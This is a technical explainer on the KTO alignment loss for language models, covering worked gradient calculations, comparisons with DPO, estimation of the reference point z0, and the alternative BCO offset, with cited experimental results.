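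This filter does nothing at the start of training, when every example, including the mislabelled ones, has an m of zero and gets the maximum weight. KTO discounts a wrong label only after other examples have pushed the response in the opposite direction, so it offers little protection if most similar responses have the same wrong label.

### One training step by hand

Suppose that z0 is 2 nats, beta is 0.1 and both lambdas are 1. The batch contains an ordinary good response, a bad response, and a good response that the policy has made far less likely than it was under the reference model. Suppose also that the learning rate is such that a gradient weight of 0.01 changes a response's log-probability by 0.1, and that updating one response leaves the others alone. (In a real network they would affect each other.)

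| | Good response | Bad response | Hard good response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability, reference model | −60 | −50 | −70 |
| Log-probability, policy | −55 | −58 | −118 |
| Log-ratio | +5 | −8 | −48 |
| m (log-ratio minus z0) | +3 | −10 | −50 |
| Value | 0.574 | 0.731 | 0.007 |
| Loss | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.993 |
| σ × (1 − σ) | 0.244 | 0.197 | 0.0066 |
| Gradient weight (times beta) | 0.0244 | 0.0197 | 0.00066 |
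| Change in log-probability | +0.244 | −0.197 | +0.0066 |
| Change in probability | +28% | −18% | +0.7% |

The hard response has by far the largest loss but the smallest update. Its loss is close to the maximum of 1, where the logistic curve is nearly flat, so a small change in the response's probability barely reduces the loss.

Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 would help by raising the hard response's gradient weight to 0.0023, about 3.5 times its former value, despite the smaller beta. The ordinary good response would have a weight of only 0.0025, so the two would count almost equally.

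Changing the offset also changes the relative influence of the examples. If z0 were 20 instead of 2, with beta back at 0.1, σ × (1 − σ) would fall to 0.149 for the ordinary good response and to 0.054 for the bad one. Training would still make the good response more likely and the bad one less likely, but the good one would have almost three times as much influence.

### How the gradient differs from DPO's

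For DPO, let m be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives a gradient that corresponds to the following step:

> beta × σ(−beta × m) × ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) )

Since 1 − σ(u) equals σ(−u), DPO's weight also appears in KTO's weight. The table sets both lambdas to 1 and omits the shared factor of beta. For KTO, the wrong direction means below z0 for a good response and above it for a bad one.

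| | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One training example | A winner and a loser | One response and its label |
| Point of comparison | The loser's log-ratio | z0 |
| Direction of the step | Winner up and loser down, with equal weight | Good response up, or bad response down |
| Weight | σ(−beta × m) | σ(−beta × m) × σ(beta × m) |
| Weight when m is zero | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weight when beta × m is 5 in the right direction | 0.007 | 0.007 |
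| Weight when beta × m is 5 in the wrong direction | 0.993 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO weight well-learned examples almost identically. When the policy strongly disagrees with the data, DPO gives the pair nearly its maximum weight, while KTO gives the response almost none. If the ordinary good response and the bad response from the worked step formed a DPO pair, each would get a gradient weight of 0.0214, close to what KTO gives them. If the hard good response replaced the ordinary one, DPO's weight would be 0.098, nearly 150 times KTO's weight on that response.

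Logistic regression, the standard way to train a classifier on yes-or-no labels, resembles DPO in this respect. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) works out KTO for a classifier that outputs a probability p that an item is good, with a reference model that always outputs 0.5. Here m equals (1 − p) × log( p/(1 − p) ). If the classifier gives a good item only a 1% chance of being good, logistic regression applies a weight of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, to the item's score. KTO, with beta at 1 and z0 held fixed, applies about 0.01.

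Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the extra factor by replacing KTO's 1 − σ with −log σ, which gives good and bad responses the DPO form of weight. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 11.0 points. Removing the curve, so that every example always had the same weight, cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 6.1. *Direct Preference Optimization* similarly reports that training without its weighting term could make the model degenerate. Reducing the weight of learned examples seems necessary in both methods. The case for reducing the weight of badly wrong examples is weaker, because the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, whose labels are noisy enough to favour a loss that ignores outliers.

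### In what sense DPO is a "human-aware" loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO and DPO in a family that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. The name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which programmers design around the limits of a machine. A loss belongs to the family if one can write it as

> the average, over the feedback data, of a × v( r − r0 ), plus a constant

Here r is the log-ratio, possibly multiplied by a factor such as beta, and v is any function that never decreases. The reference point r0 is the average of r over a chosen distribution of responses. The coefficient a can be any number except zero. Both a and v may depend on the example, but not on the policy or the reference model.

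KTO defines its reference point, z0, as the average log-ratio over responses from the policy itself, which is the KL divergence. The rationale is that people judge a response against everything else the model might have answered. In practice, KTO uses a less compute-intensive estimate, which the next section examines.

DPO fits the definition with a distribution that puts all its probability on the rejected response. The preferred response counts as a gain if its implied reward exceeds that of the rejected response, and as a loss otherwise. The value function v is log σ, and a is −1. To make the algebra work, the proof treats the rejected response as part of the prompt, so that only the preferred response is being judged.

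The loser in a DPO pair is only roughly analogous to a reference point, because DPO also trains on it. Each step pushes the loser's reward down and the winner's up, whereas KTO holds its reference point, z0, fixed during the step. DPO's value function also differs in shape from the one in prospect theory. It is concave everywhere, so its slope is steepest for large losses, where people's sensitivity diminishes.

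One way to test whether a loss is human-aware is to set the policy equal to the reference model. Every log-ratio is then zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model is used. Conditional supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate responses that follow a "good" or "bad" marker, fails this test because its loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the text. SLiC, which trains for a minimum gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, fails for the same reason.

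The definition is broad, since it requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. PPO's clipped loss also meets it, and the proof uses a reference distribution that blends two models to make the reference point zero. Nobody designed DPO or PPO with human psychology in mind. Meeting the definition shows that they compare log-ratios with a baseline. This mathematical similarity is only weak evidence that they work by reflecting human biases.

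### Choosing the lambdas, beta and the learning rate

The lambdas matter most when one label is much more common than the other. At the start of training, every example has the same σ × (1 − σ), so the total weight on good responses is proportional to lambda_D times their number, n_D, and likewise for bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the lambdas so that

> ( lambda_D × n_D ) / ( lambda_U × n_U ) is between 1 and 4/3

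and leaving one of the two at 1. With one good response for every ten bad ones, lambda_U stays at 1 and lambda_D should be between 10 and about 13.3. For user feedback in which three-quarters of the thumbs are up, as in the figures for Claude mentioned earlier, lambda_D stays at 1 and lambda_U should be between 2.25 and 3.

The range comes from experiments. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on a mixture of three preference datasets, whichever label was rarer, while equal weight worked best on UltraFeedback. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, recommends the same range. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad responses matters more, especially if the "good" examples are only the less toxic half of a pair.

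The usual advice thus gives good responses at least as much total weight as bad ones, whereas loss aversion would give bad ones more. In the same UltraFeedback experiments, with equal numbers of good and bad responses, setting lambda_D to 0.5 made bad responses count twice as much as good ones, close to the ratio of losses to gains in people's choices about money. This lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. Making good responses count twice as much as bad ones also lowered the score, to 45.3.

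Beta controls how quickly the loss flattens as an example's log-ratio moves away from z0. With a higher beta, examples lose their influence closer to z0. At 0.5, an example's weight drops to half its peak 3.5 nats from z0, compared with 18 nats at the default of 0.1 and 176 at 0.01. In DPO, beta comes from the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduce it in KTO as a measure of risk aversion, though they find that it limits drift in a similar way. On GSM8K, the model scored 54.0 with beta at 0.01, 53.5 at 0.1 and 45.0 at 0.5, but the order was different on other tests, so the default is a reasonable place to start.

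Hugging Face recommends a learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, and usually no higher than 10⁻⁶ when beta is 0.1. It advises lowering the rate along with beta, which makes sense because a lower beta lets examples keep changing the policy for longer. For small datasets, it advises making more passes through the data while keeping the rate within this range. Some users have trained successfully on only good or only bad responses. Hugging Face recommends a conservative learning rate when training on only bad responses, which give the policy examples to avoid but none to move towards.

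### Does a theory of gambling apply to text?

One objection to KTO is that Tversky and Kahneman fitted their function to choices about money, and people may not judge text in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the function is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

KTO doesn't use the numbers 0.88 and 2.25, but its analogy with gambling has another difficulty. Someone choosing a gamble can see the dollars at stake, while someone reading a chatbot's response can't see its log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. An excellent response can have a log-ratio of zero if the reference model already gave it often enough. KTO's "value" therefore scores the policy's progress on a labelled example, and no experiment has shown that it matches a reader's satisfaction.

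In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later tried to bring KTO closer to the full theory by adding back the weighting function it omits. Measuring the probabilities that people perceive across a model's huge range of possible outputs is impractical, so they made a similar assumption, that people distort these probabilities in the same way as they do for money. On instruction-following tasks, training with their modified losses on a fixed dataset matched the results of training on fresh responses from the policy. This is useful for training, but it doesn't establish that the assumption about people's perception is correct.

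KTO's loss can also be justified without the psychology. It penalises being on the wrong side of z0, and because the penalty is bounded, it limits the influence of any one wrong label, whatever the label describes. The experiments that changed the shape of the curve support using such a penalty, but they don't support the psychology behind it, since their results don't depend on how the penalty was derived. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open which value functions and reference points best describe judgements of language, and how much these differ between people and subjects.

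## How does KTO estimate its reference point, and does it stand in for the normaliser?

KTO's reference point, z0, is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt x, this is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses:

> z0(x) = the average, over responses y' drawn from π, of log( π(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x) )

Subtracting the exact reference point would cancel the normaliser, much as the second response in a DPO pair does. Computing it would require generating text during training, so KTO uses a single estimate for each batch of prompts, which takes less compute. With this estimate the normaliser no longer cancels exactly, but that harms KTO less than it would harm a regression on scores.

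### Why an exact reference point cancels the normaliser

The proof takes three lines. For the optimal policy, the rearranged solution gives every response's log-ratio:

> log-ratio(y) = r(x, y)/beta − log Z(x)

Averaging both sides over the policy's own responses turns the left side into z0. The normaliser is the same for every response to the prompt, so the averaging leaves it unchanged:

> z0(x) = (the policy's mean reward on x)/beta − log Z(x)

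Subtracting the second line from the first removes log Z(x), and multiplying by beta gives

> beta × ( log-ratio(y) − z0(x) ) = r(x, y) − the policy's mean reward on x

With an exact z0 and an optimal policy, KTO would therefore score a response by how much its reward exceeds the policy's average reward on the same prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. DPO subtracts the log-ratio of one other response, whereas KTO with an exact z0 would subtract the policy's average log-ratio over all responses.

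This doesn't make z0 an estimate of log Z(x). Suppose the reward for every response to one prompt rises by 0.5. With beta at 0.1, log Z(x) rises by 5. The optimal policy doesn't change, because every response gained equally, so the log-ratios and z0 don't change either.

z0 is also easier to estimate from samples than Z(x). Estimating Z(x) means averaging exponentials, and rare high rewards can dominate that average. The estimate of z0 averages log-ratios, which vary far less, and it requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to each sample, not rewards or labels.

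Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it too slow to generate new responses throughout training. A language model can compute the probability of an existing 200-token response in one pass, because it processes all the tokens in parallel, but it normally needs about 200 passes, one after another, to write a new one.

Girrbach and colleagues' classifier is a rare case with a simple exact formula, because it has only two outcomes. With p again as its probability of "good",

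> z0 = p × log(2p) + (1 − p) × log(2(1 − p))

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the log-ratio of "good" rises from 0 to 0.68, and z0 rises from 0 to 0.64. The gap between them peaks at about 0.28, when p is about 0.78, and then shrinks to 0.05. As the policy concentrates on one output, an exact reference point approaches that output's log-ratio.

### The easy and hard prompts again

In the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and beta at 0.1, the reference model succeeds half the time on the easy prompt and a tenth of the time on the hard one. At the optimal policy, the exact reference points are about 0.69 and 2.30 nats. A single reference point for both prompts would be the average of these two values, about 1.50.

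| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log Z(x) | 9.31 | 7.70 |
| Exact z0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Good response, log-ratio minus exact z0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bad response, log-ratio minus exact z0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Good response, log-ratio minus 1.50 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Bad response, log-ratio minus 1.50 | −10.8 | −9.2 |

The normaliser is larger on the easy prompt, while z0 is larger on the hard one. Even so, subtracting the exact z0 puts the two prompts on the same scale. For example, the response with a reward of 0.8 has an optimal log-ratio of −1.31 on the easy prompt and +0.30 on the hard one. Each log-ratio is 2 nats below z0 for its prompt, because the response's reward is 0.2 below the policy's average.

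The shared value of 1.50 breaks this agreement. Good responses to the easy prompt count as losses, at about −0.80, and equally good responses to the hard prompt count as gains, at about +0.80.

This has little effect on a KTO step. The label sets the step's direction, and the factor σ × (1 − σ) scales its size. With beta at 0.1, that factor stays within 0.2% of its maximum for the good responses on both prompts. For the bad responses, it changes from 0.197 on both prompts to 0.189 on the easy one and 0.204 on the hard one. By contrast, sharing an offset between the same two prompts in the earlier regression produced a target probability of 2.2, which is impossible.

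These figures use the true KL divergences at the optimum of the RLHF objective. KTO's estimate may differ from these divergences, and KTO may not reach the optimal policy. At the optimum, bad responses still receive 79% of the maximum weight, so further KTO training would make them rarer than they are under the optimal policy.

### How the practical estimate works

KTO builds its estimate from the responses it already has. It works on a microbatch, the group of examples that a processor handles at once. Ethayarajh and colleagues shift the responses by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second response, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first. For a microbatch of B examples, the estimate is

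> z0 estimate = the larger of 0 and (1/B) × the sum, over prompts i, of log( π(y_next|x_i) / π_ref(y_next|x_i) )

where y_next is the response that belongs to the next prompt. A question about boiling an egg might get an answer about French grammar. Suppose that four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of +3, −1, +2 and 0. Their average is 1, so z0 is 1 for all four labelled examples. If the third were −6 instead of +2, the average would be −1 and z0 would be 0.

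The shift avoids a problem with pairing each response with its own prompt. As Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, people have often chosen those responses to be clearly good or clearly bad, so their log-ratios are unusually high or low. Training also pushes these log-ratios apart directly. If good responses had reached +5 and bad ones −8, their average would be −1.5 in a batch with equal numbers of each and +3.7 in a batch that was 90% good, so the reference point would depend heavily on the mix of labels.

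To estimate z0, KTO needs an extra forward pass, in which the models compute probabilities for the mismatched pairs. This takes much less time than generating new responses, and it requires no backward pass, the stage that computes gradients, because KTO treats z0 as a constant. The microbatch must contain at least two examples so that each response can be paired with a prompt from another example.

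Averaging over the microbatch makes the estimate less noisy. If the log-ratios of individual mismatched pairs had a standard deviation of 6 nats, the standard deviation of their average would be 4.2 nats with two pairs, 3.0 with four and 1.1 with 32. An error of 3 nats in z0 lowers the weight of an example at the true reference point by 2% when beta is 0.1 and by 40% when beta is 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values of beta between 0.1 and 0.5 for reference models that already perform very well, so the quality of the estimate matters more for those models.

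Ethayarajh and colleagues stop the gradient at z0 to make training more stable. One possible reason this helps is that the formula for a bad response's value increases with z0. If the gradient passed through z0, each bad example would push the policy to make mismatched responses more likely, and each good example would push it to make them less likely. Training would then change how often the policy answers, for example, a question about eggs with French grammar, a pairing no annotator judged.

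### What the reference point does during training

The official explanation is that z0 stops the policy from making progress in a "blunt manner". If training raises the probability of a good response through a crude change that also increases the KL divergence, z0 rises too, and the response's value doesn't improve. To increase that value, the policy has to learn what specifically makes the response good.

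Because z0 has no gradient, nothing in a KTO step directly pushes the KL divergence down, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF does. Ethayarajh and colleagues say z0 exists "purely to control the loss saturation", meaning the point at which an example stops influencing the policy.

For example, suppose the policy learns a general style that raises the log-ratio of every response by 20 nats, without learning to tell good responses from bad ones. With z0 fixed at zero and beta at 0.1, each example's weight would drop to 42% of the maximum, as if the policy had already learned how to treat it. If z0 also rose by 20, every example would keep its full weight, and training could continue to separate the good responses from the bad.

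Mismatched pairs may be better suited to this purpose than to estimating a KL divergence. A change in style that doesn't depend on the prompt should also show up when responses are paired with the wrong prompts. This is a possible argument for the estimator, but Ethayarajh and colleagues don't make it, and Z(x) still doesn't cancel.

### Which way the estimate is wrong

By definition, z0 is the log-ratio averaged over responses sampled from the policy for the given prompt. An average over responses from any other source can be too low or too high, and it can be negative, which a KL divergence never is.

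The estimate of z0 can be wrong even when it uses responses to the right prompt. On the easy prompt, half of the reference model's responses are good, with a log-ratio of +0.69 at the optimal policy, and half are bad, with a log-ratio of −9.31. Their average is −4.31, but the true z0 is +0.69. On the hard prompt, the average is −6.70 and the true z0 is +2.30. Clamping at zero would remove the negative values but set both estimates to zero, losing the difference between the prompts.

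Mismatched pairs can also distort the estimate. Training may barely change the probability that the policy gives to an answer about grammar after a question about eggs, so the estimate can stay near zero even when the probabilities of responses to their own prompts change a great deal. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the estimate can also be too low because the policy may learn to make bad responses less likely after any prompt. But if it learns to make the style of good responses more likely after any prompt, the mismatched log-ratios rise, and the estimate could exceed the true KL divergence.

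Clamping either raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged, and it reduces the variance. If the unclamped average were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the clamped version would average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.58. The upward bias almost disappears when the average is well above zero. The direction of the overall bias is uncertain because mismatching can move the estimate either way.

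Hugging Face's software records KTO's reference-point estimate as "kl" in its training logs. A value near zero doesn't show that the policy has stayed close to the reference model, since clamping, or mismatched pairs that are insensitive to changes in the policy, would also produce it.

### When zero is good enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues allow developers to skip the estimate and set z0 to zero only when the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same responses that KTO will use as good examples. The model has already learned to produce those responses, so KTO mostly takes probability away from bad responses and spreads it across other responses. They expect this to cause little divergence, and report that the estimate quickly approaches zero anyway.

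*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* treats the estimate as necessary if there was no supervised fine-tuning, or if the fine-tuning used data from outside the KTO dataset. Distinguishing these cases from fine-tuning on KTO data is plausible, but it relies on how the policy is likely to behave, not on a proof that its KL divergence will stay small.

Hugging Face's implementation requires at least two examples on each device for any loss that uses the estimate. It also requires sequential sampling (taking examples in a fixed order) so that each prompt keeps the same mismatched response. Its documentation advises at least four examples per step and an effective batch size of 16 to 128.

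The two sizes differ because training software often processes several small batches before each model update. The gradient then reflects all of them, but each estimate of the reference point, z0, uses only one. A developer who reaches an effective batch size of 64 by processing two examples at a time still gets a poor estimate of z0.

### Does KTO assume that every prompt has the same normaliser?

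*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* introduced direct reward optimisation (DRO), a rival to KTO that learns a separate value for each prompt. The paper criticises KTO for assuming "a constant partition function Z for each prompt of the batch". It doesn't derive this assumption for KTO, whose formula doesn't contain Z.

The criticism doesn't apply to KTO's definition of z0, which is specific to each prompt and would cancel any Z(x). It has more force against the estimate. If c is the shared reference point, then at the optimal policy

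> beta × ( log-ratio(y) − c ) = r(x, y) − beta × ( log Z(x) + c )

If Z(x) were the same for all prompts, this would compare every reward with one common threshold. That may be the sense in which KTO assumes a constant Z. When Z(x) varies, the threshold varies with it, and the shared offset does not correct for this.

But KTO's definition doesn't call for a common threshold. It compares each reward with the policy's mean reward on the same prompt, and a shared reference point departs from that by a different amount:

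> beta × ( log-ratio(y) − c ) = r(x, y) − the policy's mean reward on x + beta × ( z0(x) − c )

The last term disappears when every prompt has the same KL divergence, whether or not the normalisers are equal. For example, when the generous judge adds 0.5 to all the rewards on one prompt, that prompt's normaliser changes, but a shared reference point remains exactly as accurate as before. A more precise criticism would be that KTO assumes a constant KL divergence within each batch.

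DRO's experiments provide some evidence that sharing an offset can be harmful. With a 770-million-parameter model, DRO beat the supervised fine-tuned model in 76.6% of comparisons when it used multiple values in each batch, and in 72.1% when it used only one. When the two versions were compared directly, the one with multiple values won 54.9% of the time. However, DRO is a regression on scores, which depends more on its offset than KTO does, so these results don't show how much a prompt-specific z0 would help KTO.

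Ethayarajh and colleagues defend their biased estimate on psychological grounds. People don't see every answer a model could give either, so they would probably judge a response against examples that come easily to mind, a habit known as the availability heuristic (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973). On this view, a person's reference point would give too much weight to outputs they had recently judged, even ones that don't fit the current prompt.

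This defence is weak. A training batch is usually a random sample from a dataset, and its examples may come from many people who never saw each other's examples and who saw each response with its own prompt. No experiment has shown that mismatched log-ratios track anyone's expectations. Even if they did, this would support the estimate as a model of human perception, while DRO's criticism concerns whether training can find the optimal policy.

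Theorem 4.2 in the KTO paper also depends on holding the reference point fixed. It states that adding a number that depends only on the prompt to a reward function changes KTO's values, but not the optimal policy or the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO beats DPO by more when people judge the outputs than when a language model does. But if the reference point were the average of the same reward over the policy's responses, it would shift by the same number, and the values wouldn't change.

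### Later definitions and replacements

Later papers that use KTO don't all define z0 the same way. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, defines it as the average KL divergence over the whole dataset and estimates it with a moving average. *ToolRec* (2026), on suggesting queries to users of on-device assistants, also describes it as an expected KL divergence across the dataset. Under these definitions, even an exact z0 is the same for every prompt, so the problem of sharing comes from the definition as well as the estimator. A moving average can draw on many batches, which reduces noise, but it also includes results from older versions of the policy.

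Other work has made the reference point more specific. *Step-KTO* (2025), which uses labels on the individual steps of mathematical solutions, keeps the KL divergence for a single prompt. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* adds a second reference point for the functions within a program, measuring the divergence over one function's tokens given the prompt and the functions before it.

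Direct tests of the estimator seem to be rare. The closest involves diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Their exact response probabilities are impractical to compute, so training relies on random estimates of a lower bound, and also estimating a KL divergence would take a great deal of computation. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the mismatched pairs. It averages the estimated log-ratios of the labelled responses with their own prompts, an option that Ethayarajh and colleagues had rejected, and doesn't clamp the average at zero.

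Jindal and colleagues prove that, among offsets that take one value across a batch, this average minimises the noise that the random probability estimates add to the gap between each log-ratio and the offset. Adding any fixed constant to the average would leave the noise equally low, so the proof supports centring the log-ratios but does not show which level of offset is right for learning, or that the average is close to the KL divergence.

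*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) replaces z0 with an offset called a reward shift. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) contrasts this offset with KTO's batch estimate.

### What happens without a reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether their estimate helps by training the same model on UltraFeedback with the estimate and with z0 fixed at zero.

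| Test | KTO with estimated z0 | KTO with z0 = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 52.6 | 49.0 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 31.2 | 29.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| Average | 39.9 | 38.1 |

Every score fell with z0 at zero, though three fell by less than half a point. The model had earlier been fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat, so this is a case where Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary. Without it, KTO kept most of its lead over DPO in the same experiment. DPO scored 40.0 on GSM8K and 44.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, 9.5 and 4.9 points below KTO with z0 at zero.

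The size of the effect is uncertain. All the GSM8K scores in this comparison are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if the test used 200 questions. If so, the 4-point drop is a difference of eight questions, which could easily be due to chance. The effect goes in the same direction on all six tests, which is stronger evidence than any single result, but it still comes from one model and one dataset.

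The gains were larger for diffusion models. Jindal and colleagues tested their batch average against using no offset at three combinations of beta and learning rate. A language model judged the responses against the starting model's.

| Beta | Learning rate | Win rate, no offset | Win rate, batch average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% |
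| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% |

Win rates also varied less across these settings with the offset, by about 1 point compared with about 5 without it. The experiment doesn't show whether mismatched pairs would have worked as well, and diffusion models have a source of noise that ordinary language models lack.

Both experiments support using some offset rather than none. Neither compares a shared offset with an exact z0 for each prompt, so they don't measure what KTO loses by giving up the cancellation. A researcher could run that comparison on a small model by sampling several responses to every prompt, averaging their log-ratios, and training once with those averages and once with the usual estimate.

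## What can replace KTO's reference point when the labels are binary?

KTO estimates its reference point, z0, from mismatched prompts and responses, and replaces any negative estimate with zero. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) also learns from good and bad labels, but its offset is the midpoint between the average implied rewards of good and bad responses. This midpoint is often negative. Simpler methods set the offset to zero, and some newer methods focus on correcting the labels.

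### The policy as a classifier

A binary classifier computes a number for each item, called a logit, and the logistic function σ turns it into a probability. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, which first appeared in 2024 and came out in revised form at the ACL conference in 2025, the logit is the policy's implied reward:

> P(y is a good response to x) = σ( beta × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

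Training minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. BCO also subtracts an offset, delta, from the implied reward:

> loss on a good response = −log σ( implied reward − delta )
>
> loss on a bad response = −log σ( delta − implied reward )

There is no separate classifier network, so the classifier can improve only if the policy's own probabilities change, making good responses more likely and bad ones less likely.

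These formulas are close to KTO's with a logarithm added, which changes which examples get the most weight. Like DPO, BCO gives an example nearly the maximum weight when the policy strongly contradicts its label. In the training step worked out earlier, the hard good response was 50 nats below the offset, and KTO's weight on it was 0.0066 (before multiplying by beta). BCO's would be 0.993. The larger weight helps if the label is correct but hurts if it is wrong. In the KTO ablation described earlier, this form of loss lowered the GSM8K score, so the logarithm isn't clearly an improvement.

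### Why the loss bounds DPO's from above

The argument for BCO is that its loss is always larger than DPO's, so making it small makes the DPO loss small too. To prove this, take a good response and a bad response to the same prompt, with implied rewards R_w and R_l, and define

> a = R_w − delta, and b = delta − R_l

Adding these gives a + b = R_w − R_l, whatever delta is. Since −log σ(u) equals log(1 + exp(−u)), the losses are

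> DPO loss = log( 1 + exp(−(a + b)) )
>
> BCO loss = log( 1 + exp(−a) ) + log( 1 + exp(−b) ) = log( 1 + exp(−a) + exp(−b) + exp(−(a + b)) )

The BCO loss has two extra terms inside the logarithm, and both are positive, so it must be larger. Their sum is the error term:

> error term = exp( −(R_w − delta) ) + exp( R_l − delta )

DPO's loss has both responses inside one logarithm. BCO's loss has one term that depends only on the good response and another that depends only on the bad one, so training can average each term over a separate set of labels.

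The bound is loose before training, when every implied reward and the offset are zero. The DPO loss is then 0.69 and the BCO loss is 1.39. An upper bound can also have a different minimum from the loss it bounds, and the paper lists this among its limitations.

### Deriving the offset

The bound holds for any delta, so BCO chooses the one that makes the error term smallest. Multiplying the two parts of the error term gives exp(−(R_w − R_l)), which doesn't depend on delta. When two positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting the parts equal gives

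> delta = (R_w + R_l) / 2

Unpaired data have no second response from which to compute this midpoint, so BCO uses averages over the two groups of labels:

> delta = ( mean implied reward of good responses + mean implied reward of bad responses ) / 2

To reduce noise, BCO keeps an exponential moving average, which shifts slightly towards the latest batch at each step. Replacing individual rewards with group means is an approximation. A single offset for many pairs minimises the average error term exactly only in special cases, such as when both groups' rewards are normally distributed with the same spread.

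BCO computes the offset from responses paired with their own prompts, so it doesn't need KTO's extra forward pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided these pairs, partly because a plain average of their log-ratios depends on the mix of labels. BCO removes that dependence by averaging good and bad responses separately and taking the midpoint. If good responses average +5 and bad ones −8, the midpoint is −1.5 whether the batch is 50% good or 90% good.

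### The midpoint on the easy and hard prompts

In the running example, rewards are 1 and 0 and beta is 0.1, so the optimal log-ratio is 10 − log Z(x) for a good response and −log Z(x) for a bad one. The exact midpoint, in log-ratio units, is therefore

> 5 − log Z(x)

The exact midpoint is −4.31 on the easy prompt and −2.70 on the hard one. Both values are negative, so an offset clamped at zero can't match either. Subtracting the midpoint cancels the normaliser, leaving every good response at +5 and every bad one at −5.

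BCO can't normally do this for each prompt, because it may have only one response to each. A single offset for these two prompts would be about −3.50. The table shows the effect of this offset and the weights that BCO's loss would apply, before multiplying by beta.

| | Easy, good | Easy, bad | Hard, good | Hard, bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal log-ratio | +0.69 | −9.31 | +2.30 | −7.70 |
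| Minus the prompt's own midpoint | +5.00 | −5.00 | +5.00 | −5.00 |
| Minus the shared midpoint | +4.20 | −5.80 | +5.80 | −4.20 |
| Weight, own midpoint | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Weight, shared midpoint | 0.397 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| Weight, offset of zero | 0.483 | 0.283 | 0.443 | 0.317 |

With an offset of zero, the good response to the easy prompt has 1.7 times the weight of the bad one. The shared midpoint reduces this ratio to 1.1 but does much less to tighten the bound. On the easy prompt, the DPO loss is 0.31, while the BCO loss is 0.99 with an offset of zero and 0.95 with the exact midpoint. If the midpoint improves training, the better balance between good and bad examples seems a more likely reason than the tighter bound.

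### Does clamping at zero hold KTO back?

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* attributes part of KTO's weaker performance to the clamp, which stops the reference point z0 from going below zero. The paper argues that KTO anchors the average implied reward at z0, because it raises the rewards of good responses relative to z0 and lowers those of bad ones. But the average implied reward over the reference model's responses is −beta × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference model. The clamp would therefore keep the policy too close to where it started.

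The identity is correct, but KTO's loss has no term that holds the average at z0. Each label sets the direction of a step, and z0 affects only its size. With z0 at zero, KTO's weights at the optimum for the easy prompt are 0.250 for the good response and 0.203 for the bad one. The good response's weight is 23% larger, which works against a fall in the average but doesn't prevent it.

The criticism also compares two different averages. KTO defines z0 as KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio over the policy's responses. This is never negative, so clamping is a reasonable correction to an estimate of it. The negative KL divergence in the criticism is the average log-ratio over the reference model's responses. This average equals BCO's midpoint only when the reference model gives good and bad responses equally often, as on the easy prompt. On the hard prompt, the average is −6.70 and the midpoint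 is −2.70. The disagreement is over which quantity makes the best offset, and removing KTO's clamp wouldn't settle it.

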